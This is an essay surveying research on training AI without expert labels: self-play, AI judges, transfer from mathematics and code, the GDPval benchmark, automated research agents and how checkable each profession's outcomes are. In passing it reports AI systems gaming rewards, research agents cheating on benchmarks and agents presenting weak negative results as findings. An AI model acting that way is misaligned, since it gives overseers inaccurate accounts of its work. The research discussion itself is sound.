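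A model can also infer the criteria from experts' finished work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics on which expert writing outscores the current writing model's work by as much as possible. RL then improves the writing model against those rubrics, and the process repeats until no clear gap remains. This produced large gains on academic papers, literary fiction and Wikipedia sections. The researchers caution that the learned rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't fully capture expert quality. The method doesn't require experts to grade or write criteria, but it still uses their writing as the standard. Once the judge can't tell the two apart, nothing in the method trains it to reward writing that is better than the experts'.

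### Self-play with a judge, and without one

Some methods use no new expert data. In Meta's Language Self-Play (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*), one model acts as both a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. A reward model scores several answers to each request. The Solver is rewarded for answers that score above its average on that request, and the Challenger is rewarded for requests on which that average is low.

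Suppose the Solver's four answers to a request score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average over all current requests is 0.7. The four answers average 0.5, so the best one gets a reward of +0.3 and the worst gets −0.3. The Challenger gets +0.2, because the Solver's average on this request is 0.2 below the overall average.

This reward encourages impossible requests. The Challenger wrote a sensible question about Montessori classrooms after 500 rounds, but after 1,000 it requested instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense", and with one reward model the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code. To control this, the researchers had the original model score each exchange out of seven for qualities such as a clear request and a helpful answer, and added that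 score to both players' rewards.

Kuba and colleagues tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the original model. Against itself, the original model would win a third of comparisons and tie another third. After self-play, the model won 40.6%. Ordinary RL on an existing set of requests gave 40.9%, and self-play after that RL gave 43.1%. So the model could write its own requests with almost no loss in performance. But it still needed a reward model trained on preference data, and the researchers say that the quality of the reward model's judgment and human knowledge of the physical world both limit the result.

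Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, remove the judge too. A Proposer writes a question and a short hint, and a Generator answers the question without the hint. The program then measures how much less likely that answer would have been if the Generator had seen the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\,\mathrm{hint}}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_t$ is the probability the Generator gives token $t$ without the hint, and $p_t^{\,\mathrm{hint}}$ is its probability with the hint. A token with probability 0.6 without the hint and 0.3 with it contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69. The value of $\delta$ is near zero if the question is easy or the hint is useless. The Proposer's reward is $\delta$ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions.

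The Generator then answers each question with and without the hint and learns to prefer its hinted answer even when it can't see the hint. Huang and colleagues train only on the half of the pairs with the smaller $\delta$, partly because a hint with a very large effect may give away the answer. They also discard hinted answers that are repetitive or more than 2.5 times as long as the unhinted ones.

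| Score (%) | Qwen3-8B, before | after two rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, before | after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 8.94 | 8.47 | 24.12 | 27.86 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.19 | 12.40 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Average of seven scores | 33.95 | 35.43 | 42.77 | 43.90 |

The gains are small and uneven. Qwen improved most clearly in mathematics, although more than 70% of its training pairs concerned advice, writing and other open-ended tasks. Four of the seven scores come from variants of one instruction-following test. An AI judge marks AlpacaEval, so measuring open-ended answers still requires a judge, even though training does not.

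The larger problem is that $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not how much it improves it. A hint that a tight chest is nearly always a strained muscle would greatly change the reply to our patient, and the Generator would learn to prefer the more dangerous reply. The filters check length, repetition and the size of the change, so they wouldn't reliably catch this. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method approaches the best possible model, but only if the hinted answers are mostly better.

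### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also cause *model collapse*, in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's text and loses variety and accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, and Huang and colleagues cite their paper as a reason to filter training data.

When models learn from other models' output, rare knowledge is the easiest to lose. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's answers about chest pain mentions a torn aorta, and the next model is trained only on 1,000 of those answers. The chance that none of them mentions it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples to learn from, and neither do the models trained on its output. Small errors can also build up from one model to the next, because nothing in the text marks them as errors.

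Information from outside the model prevents it from training on its own mistakes. AlphaGo Zero got this information from the rules of Go. Developers can also keep some of the original data, as DeepMind did with measured structures for AlphaFold and human proofs for AlphaProof. Using the model to filter its own output is weaker protection, because mistakes it makes consistently will pass the filter.

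Open-ended work has no equivalent of the rules of Go, so protection against narrowing has to come from human text kept in the training data or from a judge. A judge can also narrow the model's outputs, because RL pushes the model toward whatever the judge scores highest.

### Recognizing good work and producing it

A system could surpass the experts its judge learned from if recognizing good work is easier than producing it. Many readers, for example, can tell a gripping story from a dull one but couldn't write the gripping one. This is the usual reply to the concern that such a system should end up no better than the experts, and it also applies to Silver and Sutton's ceiling on human approval.

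In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could pick the best of its own short stories. The model wrote several stories for one prompt, compared every pair and kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 picked the chosen story over a single story written without selection more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

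They then used this ability for training. A frozen copy of the original model compared eight drafts in pairs, and each draft's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. The judge started with one criterion, such as a coherent plot, and another was added every 100 steps. The newest criterion always had half the weight, so with three in use the weights were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Adding criteria changes the target before the model can exploit it. With only one criterion, the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell, even though the score on that criterion kept rising. With changing criteria, the model also kept 93% of its original entropy (a measure of how varied its word choices are), compared with 73% under a fixed rubric.

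Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can use its own judgment to improve its writing, but it is less clear how much it can improve. The trained 4-billion-parameter model was still losing to larger models without this training. It won 40.0% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12.1% before training, and 27.9% with the 14-billion one, up from 1.8%. Nobody compared it with professional authors.

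The method still depends on human input, because someone has to write the rubric by hand. On HealthBench, 13 general criteria raised the score slightly more than physician-written rubrics for each conversation did (14.6% against 13.5%), but Motwani and colleagues had built the 13 criteria from those rubrics.

An AI judge could become more accurate than the people who taught it by pooling their opinions. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A judge that learned from thousands of ratings might likewise be more reliable than most of the raters. But pooling doesn't remove errors that the raters share. A judge trained on the ratings of doctors in 1800 would have marked down an answer that advised against bloodletting. Correcting it would have taken evidence of what happened to patients, because more ratings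 from the same doctors would have repeated the error.

Recognizing good work is also easier than producing it only when the quality is visible in the work. Readers can judge a story from the text alone. They can also see whether medical advice is clear and complete, but to tell whether it is right they need much of the knowledge it took to write it. A judge without that knowledge rewards advice that looks right. This fits the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing and lowered it by 28.9 in medicine, though the paper does not explain the improvement in writing.

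## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Developers could avoid the trouble with medical rubrics if training on other tasks made a model better at medicine. Mathematics and code offer cheap and fairly reliable rewards. If training on them also improves a model's legal advice or business strategy, those fields may need no expert data of their own beyond the base model's training data. Improvement in a field that training didn't cover is called *transfer*.

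Some transfer is plausible because R1-Zero learned to check its work and to try another approach when one failed, and a lawyer reviewing a contract does both. But the lawyer also has to know the law, including what courts have decided, and a model can't learn that from olympiad problems.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the same settings and giving each copy 40,000 problems from a single area. They compared each copy with the original model on 16 benchmarks. The "knowledge" questions cover law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

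| Copy trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | better | better | worse |
| Code | no clear gain | better | worse |
| Knowledge | better | about the same | worse |

Training on mathematics improved the model's coding, but training on mathematics or code didn't help with law, medicine or finance. Oddly, training on knowledge questions improved its mathematics but made it worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions already involve the kinds of reasoning that mathematics needs. A simpler possibility is that such a small model doesn't know enough law or medicine, and a right-or-wrong reward can't supply the missing facts.

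When Hu and colleagues changed the RL algorithm or the starting model, the gain in mathematics still exceeded the gain elsewhere by about 5 points. A model with 3 billion parameters did improve by 1.4 points outside mathematics, but that figure includes code.

They also tested 18 models that other groups had trained with RL. On average these gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others. The averages hide a great deal, since eight of the 18 got worse even in their own field. Three of them came from Absolute Zero, the method in which a model sets itself programming puzzles:

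| Absolute Zero model | Change on code (points) | Change on everything else (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

The last column varies by 48 points, so practice at code does not have a steady effect on other fields. Some of the variation probably comes from how the models lay out their answers. Before its RL training, one finance model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score around a third, so the test can't have been measuring medical knowledge, and the model's fall to 1.3% after training is weak evidence about its ability in medicine.

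Even transfer from mathematics to code is unreliable. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics steadily improved results on other mathematics tests, easy and hard, but barely helped with code or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In Karan and Du's experiments, RL on mathematics made one model much better at programming and another worse.

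In 2026, *Where and What to Reward?* found that a verifier's rewards soon stopped improving answers to open-ended requests. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Hu and colleagues' law and medicine tests mostly use exam-style questions with fixed answers. The evidence is therefore against strong transfer in small models, but it does not settle the question for large ones.

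### Why commercial models don't settle it

Commercial models are large enough and have improved a lot at professional work, but companies train them on many kinds of data at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved at professional work because of better computer use combined with targeted training for professional settings. OpenAI also trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

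If a company's new model scores 10 points higher than the old one on a legal test, some of the gain may come from a better base model, some from tasks and rubrics that lawyers wrote, and some from transfer from checkable tasks. Outsiders see only the total gain. Companies may also train towards the tests themselves, since they use standard evaluations to train and optimize their models, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

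### GDPval

The best-known test of professional work is *GDPval*, built at OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are based on their own work in 44 occupations and would take an expert seven hours on average. One task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to make a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, showing every microphone and monitor.

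An expert in the same occupation then sees two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and ranks them. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Because ties count, two equally good professionals would each score above 50% against the other. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, each would score 55%.

| Model | Score reported | Wins or ties against a professional (%) |
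|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9 |

The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 figures come from Fortune (2025), and the 2026 figures from OpenAI. Scores rose 46 points in under a year, but part of that gain may come from better presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by 5 points just by telling it to check its work and its layouts.

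The test still depends on experts, who wrote the tasks, produced the work that models are judged against, and took more than an hour on average to grade each comparison. In the original study, each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all, about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. The grading isn't perfectly blind, since some models have recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

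Later scores are harder to compare with an expert's. OpenAI listed no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 points on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects. Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. Its panel of judges compares models' work only with that of other models, so its ratings don't measure how often judges would prefer a model's work to a professional's. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Elo rating, 1866, but its nearest rivals were too close to separate from it. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer its work to that of the reference model, rated 1600, about 82% of the time.

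We can't infer from GPT-6 Astra's skill at mathematics how well it will do office work. It solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83.0%. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its rating on the GDPval tasks was about 45 points lower than Sol's, which means judges would prefer its work only about 44% of the time. This may be because Astra did less work, using 24 turns per task where Sol used 45. On another Artificial Analysis test, made of multi-week office projects, Astra gained about 90 points.

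GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do. Its prompts supply all the necessary context, and it excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten know-how, proprietary software or conversations with other people. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a harder test covering 11 fields, including law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, and that one finance task requires searching about 2,000 files for the facts of a company purchase. These scores don't rule out transfer, because pass-or-fail grading gives the same mark to a nearly finished job and a hopeless one.

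Benchmarks cover little or none of the work in most jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had at least one task covered by five or more test questions, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor sells expert data and counted only a selection of benchmarks that models hadn't yet mastered, so the true coverage is probably higher.

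### Two attempts to automate research

AI research includes both checkable and open-ended work. Two 2026 studies gave each kind to agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in models that public benchmarks already measure, such as deceiving users, flattering them and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, received a score and tried again. Each benchmark's score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

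$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to close as much of the gap as possible, measured as a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.6 on another and none on a third, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising scores on only the easiest benchmarks.

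The agents reduced all ten behaviours. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, so the success depended on people building several good measurements of each behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. It is more telling that agents who started from a human idea did no better than agents who chose their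 own direction, so expert guidance added nothing measurable where a score existed. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate the benchmark.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

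The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, much like those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither spent half of its credit. Rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software gave similar results.

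The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Those reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and carried on. So the models could recognize much of what was wrong with the research but could not fix it.

If practice at checkable tasks built general research judgment, we would expect Claude Opus 4.8 to show more of it here. But the two studies differ in other ways besides whether a score existed. Kirgis and colleagues compared each agent with months of human work, whereas Chen and colleagues compared theirs with ideas that took a day at most. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two papers, and their graders knew they were judging an AI's work and may have favoured their own approach. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the model's training was on checkable tasks.

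The graders caught the errors because they had spent months on the same questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much AI safety research is hard to supervise this way, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would vary the training and keep everything else the same:

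1. Start with one large base model and teach it to follow instructions and lay out its answers, using rewards that a program can check. This prevents a model from losing marks for untidiness.
2. Keep one copy as it is. Train a second with RL on mathematics, code and formal proofs only, and a third for the same number of steps with rubrics that lawyers wrote.
3. Give all three new legal tasks from unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did with research questions.
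4. Have lawyers who don't know which copy wrote what compare the results, with some human work mixed in.

If the three copies score $S$, $M$ and $E$ in that order, the share of the expert-trained gain that transfer alone achieves is

$$T = \frac{M-S}{E-S}$$

With scores of 30, 36 and 50, $T$ is 0.3. A value near 1 would mean that training on mathematics and code can replace nearly all the expert data in law, and a value near 0 would mean that it can replace almost none. $T$ is unreliable if the rubrics barely raise the score, because $E-S$ is then close to zero. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether $T$ rises with model size.

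Grading would be affordable. Reliably detecting that lawyers prefer one copy's work 55% of the time rather than 50% takes about 800 independent comparisons. At an hour each and Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, these would cost about $90,000, less than half of what DeepSeek spent on the R1-Zero run. Training several copies of a much larger model would cost far more, and few organizations could do it.

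Of the models that companies have described in detail, R1-Zero is the closest to the second copy, but DeepSeek had no copy trained on expert rubrics to compare it with.

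## Which professions have checkable outcomes: cost, delay and dispute

Grading legal work takes lawyers because a contract or a closing argument has no answer key. But legal work still has outcomes, such as court rulings, just as engineering and medicine do when a bridge fails or a patient recovers. A developer that could turn such outcomes into rewards would need fewer experts to grade answers and write rubrics. Professions differ greatly in how easily a developer could do this, and so do the tasks within one job.

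### Three measures

*Cost* is the resources needed to find out how one more piece of work turned out. *Delay* is the time between doing the work and being able to find out. *Contestability* is how much competent people disagree about whether a known outcome was good. These largely overlap with the conditions in Wei's verifier's law, but they separate the time a check takes from the wait before anyone can make it. For example, checking a forecast of tomorrow's rain takes a second, but nobody can do it until tomorrow.

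Cost limits how many attempts a developer can score, and delay limits how many rounds of learning fit into a project. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each starting from the model the previous step produced. If every outcome took an hour to arrive, those steps would take about 14 months, and if every outcome took a day, they would take 28 years. Scoring more attempts at once would reduce the number of steps, but only to a point.

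Training on recorded outcomes avoids the wait for new ones. GraphCast could learn from past weather because forecasts don't change the weather, so a new forecast can be graded against an old record. Records are much less useful for grading actions. A patient's file shows what happened after the treatment she received, but not what would have happened with a different treatment recommended by a model.

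The effect of contestability depends on why people disagree. Suppose two people mark the same answers, make independent random mistakes, and disagree on a share $D$ of them. To detect a given difference in quality, a developer then needs more marks than it would from perfect markers, by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-2D}$$

The physicians who marked HealthBench answers disagreed 22.5% of the time, which gives a factor of 1.8; a 40% rate would give a factor of 5. So random disagreement raises the cost of training but doesn't rule it out. Collecting more opinions won't settle a disagreement about aims, though. If one economist wants a policy to raise growth and another wants it to reduce poverty, the developer has to decide whose aims count.

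Buyers often can't check the outcome themselves. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) calls qualities that a buyer can't judge even after using a service *credence qualities*. Its example is the removal of an appendix. The operation is worthwhile only if the organ was diseased, but the patient feels the same afterwards either way. A system rewarded for patients' satisfaction could therefore learn to recommend needless operations.

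### When experience makes people expert

People also learn from outcomes, so the same factors affect how good human experts become. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein brought together two lines of research that seemed to conflict. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments, while Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns.

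Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers drew out the signs they relied on, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had learned these signs from blood test results, which came back fairly quickly.

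As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. An expert's certainty is therefore poor evidence that a rubric or ranking is good.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict between research on decisions and research on thinking to the fields each had studied. Research on decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, whereas research on thinking had looked at stable subjects such as physics. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that training produces expertise only if feedback is immediate and accurate. Their definition of an expert includes superior, reproducible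 performance, whereas some researchers accept credentials or reputation.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called fields with accurate, reliable feedback *kind* and those where feedback is absent or biased *wicked*. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives meteorology as his example of a kind field. His best-known wicked case is a doctor in the early 20th century who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He was often right because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. An AI system could make the same error if its actions affected the outcomes used to score it.

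This research weakens the case for expert judgment in the fields where developers depend on it most. Outcomes in those fields are slow or missing, so experts have had the least chance to learn from their own results. The problem is smaller where experts can draw on other people's evidence. A doctor who writes a rubric for chest pain relies on large trials as well as on the patients she remembers.

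### Learning from outcomes instead of experts' labels

A *label* is the answer attached to a training example. It can come from an expert's judgment or from what later happened, and psychologists compared the two long before modern AI. Kahneman and Klein describe Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as academic success and relapse. Simple statistical formulas beat human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every case, despite using only part of the information the clinicians had.

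In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula imitating an expert can be more accurate than the expert. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test scores, then fitted a formula to predict each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

The formulas did better because they were consistent. Suppose 64% of the variation in a clinician's answers follows a steady rule and the rest is noise. If the steady part has a correlation of 0.5 with the true diagnosis, the clinician's actual answers have a correlation of only $0.5\times\sqrt{0.64}=0.4$. A formula that captures the rule without the noise has a correlation of 0.5. Imitation can therefore outperform the person imitated, but only by a limited amount. It also keeps the clinician's consistent errors, which training on outcomes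 could correct.

Such an error can occur in grading knee X-rays. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale from the 1950s, and Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, while differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

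A network trained to copy the radiologists' grades would presumably have missed whatever the grades miss. The patients' reports took a few minutes each, were available immediately, and needed no radiologist. They still came from people, but patients know something about their knees that an expert can't see. Predicting pain is easier than knowing how to relieve it, though. To learn whether surgery would help patients with high predicted pain, doctors would have to operate on some of them and compare them with the rest.

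Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, measured persuasion partly by donations and found that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money. When researchers can count what a listener gave, no judge has to score the conversation. A developer could use the same amount as a reward, at little cost and with almost no delay. But money raised measures how well the appeal worked, and a false story about a starving child might work very well. The developer would need a separate check for whether the appeal was honest or left the donor glad to have given.

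### The RL Feasibility Index

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built an index that scores jobs across the whole economy, using O\*NET, a US database that lists 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, first classified each task by whether it needed a physical body. The 43.9% of tasks that did got a score of zero, because the index concerns training in software. The model then scored the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

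| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can decide whether the work is right | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The setting is cheap to copy on a computer | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals arrive at once and for each step | 5.9 |
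| Tool access | The work is text or code, or software can do it directly | 6.6 |
| Output | The task produces something that can be graded by itself | 6.6 |

If $\bar S$ is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is

$$\frac{\bar S-1}{9}\times 100$$

A task with an average of 7.3 scores 70. An occupation's index is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. A job with two equally important tasks, one scoring 70 and one physical task scoring 0, gets 35.

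Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Tax preparers ranked seventh, at 70.9. Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. The model's instructions are to score the same task differently in different jobs. For example, drafting letters is easier to train for a legal secretary, who uses templates, than for a chief executive.

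Earlier measures covered what language models could already help with. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known, which rates whether a model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Across all occupations, its main version has a correlation of 0.91 with the new index. After Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and it was slightly negative (−0.10) for the version scored by people. So the two measures agree mainly in rating physical work as hard for AI.

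The disagreements between the two indexes closely track how easily outcomes can be checked. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators score high on the new index and low on the old one, because instruments show immediately whether their decisions worked. Chief executives and musicians score low on the new index and high on the old one. So do editors, writers and physicists when the comparison covers only non-physical tasks, because a language model saves them time on work that is hard to check. Proofreaders work on the same manuscripts as editors, but a spelling correction is easier to check than a decision to cut a chapter.

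The index is a limited guide to dependence on experts, because its verification score gives credit for rubrics and AI judges. A high score means that a developer could build the training, possibly by hiring experts to write the criteria. The equal weighting is also questionable. A task with a 1 for verification and an 8 on everything else gets 68, close to the tax preparers' score, although nobody can check the work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by saying that a task that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify suits RL no better than the reverse. This seems to be a reason to give the lowest score the most weight instead.

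Another weakness is that the scoring relies on language models. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97 across occupations. But all three learned from much the same text and could share misconceptions about what, say, a yardmaster does. Nobody has yet compared the index with the jobs that companies actually automate, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink name as the next step.

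### What economists add

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put delay at the centre of a theory of automation. Their cost of verifying a task is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the reviewer's wage, $t$ is the time until the truth comes out, and $S$ is the reviewer's experience, which helps her to foresee the result. Take a reviewer who earns $100 an hour and has an $S$ of 5. A compiler reports an error almost at once, so the cost of checking is close to zero. An investment that takes five years to prove itself, or about 10,000 working hours, costs $200,000 to verify. Nobody spends five years checking, of course. The formula puts a price on being responsible for the result until it is known.

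More expertise doesn't always make checking cheaper. If a reviewer with twice the experience charges three times as much, the investment costs $300,000 to verify. Catalini and colleagues conclude that experts will check work where mistakes are expensive for the company that makes them, as in medicine and finance, and that companies will often use AI without proper checks elsewhere. Their theory sorts tasks by whether it is cheaper to automate them than to pay a person and whether the check fits the budget:

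| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

They place corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital among the tasks that are too expensive to audit. An AI system can produce a persuasive strategy, and the company may not find out for years that it was bad.

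The formula combines the cost of checking an outcome with the delay before it can be checked, but the two matter separately for training. After five years, anyone can read the investment's return off a statement for free. A developer with old records could train a model on thousands of such returns, though only to predict them. The formula also leaves out dispute, on the assumption that the truth eventually comes out. For many policies it never does, because economists still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

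The theory describes a way in which automation could increase dependence on experts. People gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and it fades over time. In the simplest version, experience ($S$) settles at the share of time spent on routine work plus practice, divided by the rate of fading. With 0.4 of a person's time on routine work, 0.1 on practice and a fading rate of 0.1, $S$ settles at 5. If AI reduces routine work to 0.1, $S$ falls to 2, and verifying that investment costs $500,000 at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They also note that reviewers' corrections become training data, so experts who check AI's work are helping to replace themselves. The paper does not test these model predictions against data.

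Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, are more optimistic about doing without hired experts. In their theory, doing a job produces data about it as a by-product, and that data makes AI better at the job. They regard the hiring of lawyers and doctors to label data as a possible "cold start" problem, which ends once AI can do the task at all. One version of the theory gives AI's productivity at a task as

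$$\max\{0,\ f D^{\eta}-C\}$$

$D$ is the amount of data, $\eta$ is an exponent below 1 that makes each extra unit of data less useful, $C$ is the threshold that useful data must reach before AI can start work, and $f$ measures how quickly useful data builds up. They suggest that $f$ is higher for tasks that are easier to verify. AI can start work once $D$ exceeds $(C/f)^{1/\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 10, AI needs more than 100 units of data when $f$ is 1 and more than 25 when $f$ is 2. In this example, doubling $f$ cuts the expert labelling needed to a quarter.

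This fits tasks such as driving, where a car records both what it did and whether it crashed. It fits contested work less well. A law firm produces thousands of briefs a year, each an expert trace, but its files rarely show whether another argument would have done better. More briefs would give AI more to imitate but not a better reward. Farboodi and colleagues also let data from one task improve AI at another, and find that a connected chain of such links eventually leads to full automation. The strength of these links depends on how well learning transfers between tasks, which they describe as fiercely debated.

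### Twelve professions compared

The table rates one central outcome in each profession on cost, delay and dispute. Cost is low if another check takes almost no resources, medium if it takes a test or some of a person's time, and high if it takes a study or a rare event. "Estimate" marks ratings that no study cited here measured, so they rest only on how people usually do the work.

| Profession and outcome | Cost | Delay | Contestability | Basis |
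|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting: did it rain? | low | hours to days | low | *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* for the good feedback; cost is an estimate |
| Power plant operation: did the plant stay within its limits? | low | seconds | low | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
| Fundraising: how much did people give? | low | minutes | low for the sum, high for the fairness of the appeal | Hackenburg and colleagues for the sum; the rest is an estimate |
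| Tax preparation: does the return follow the rules? | low | seconds for the sums, years for an audit | low, except in grey areas | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink for routine work; delay is an estimate |
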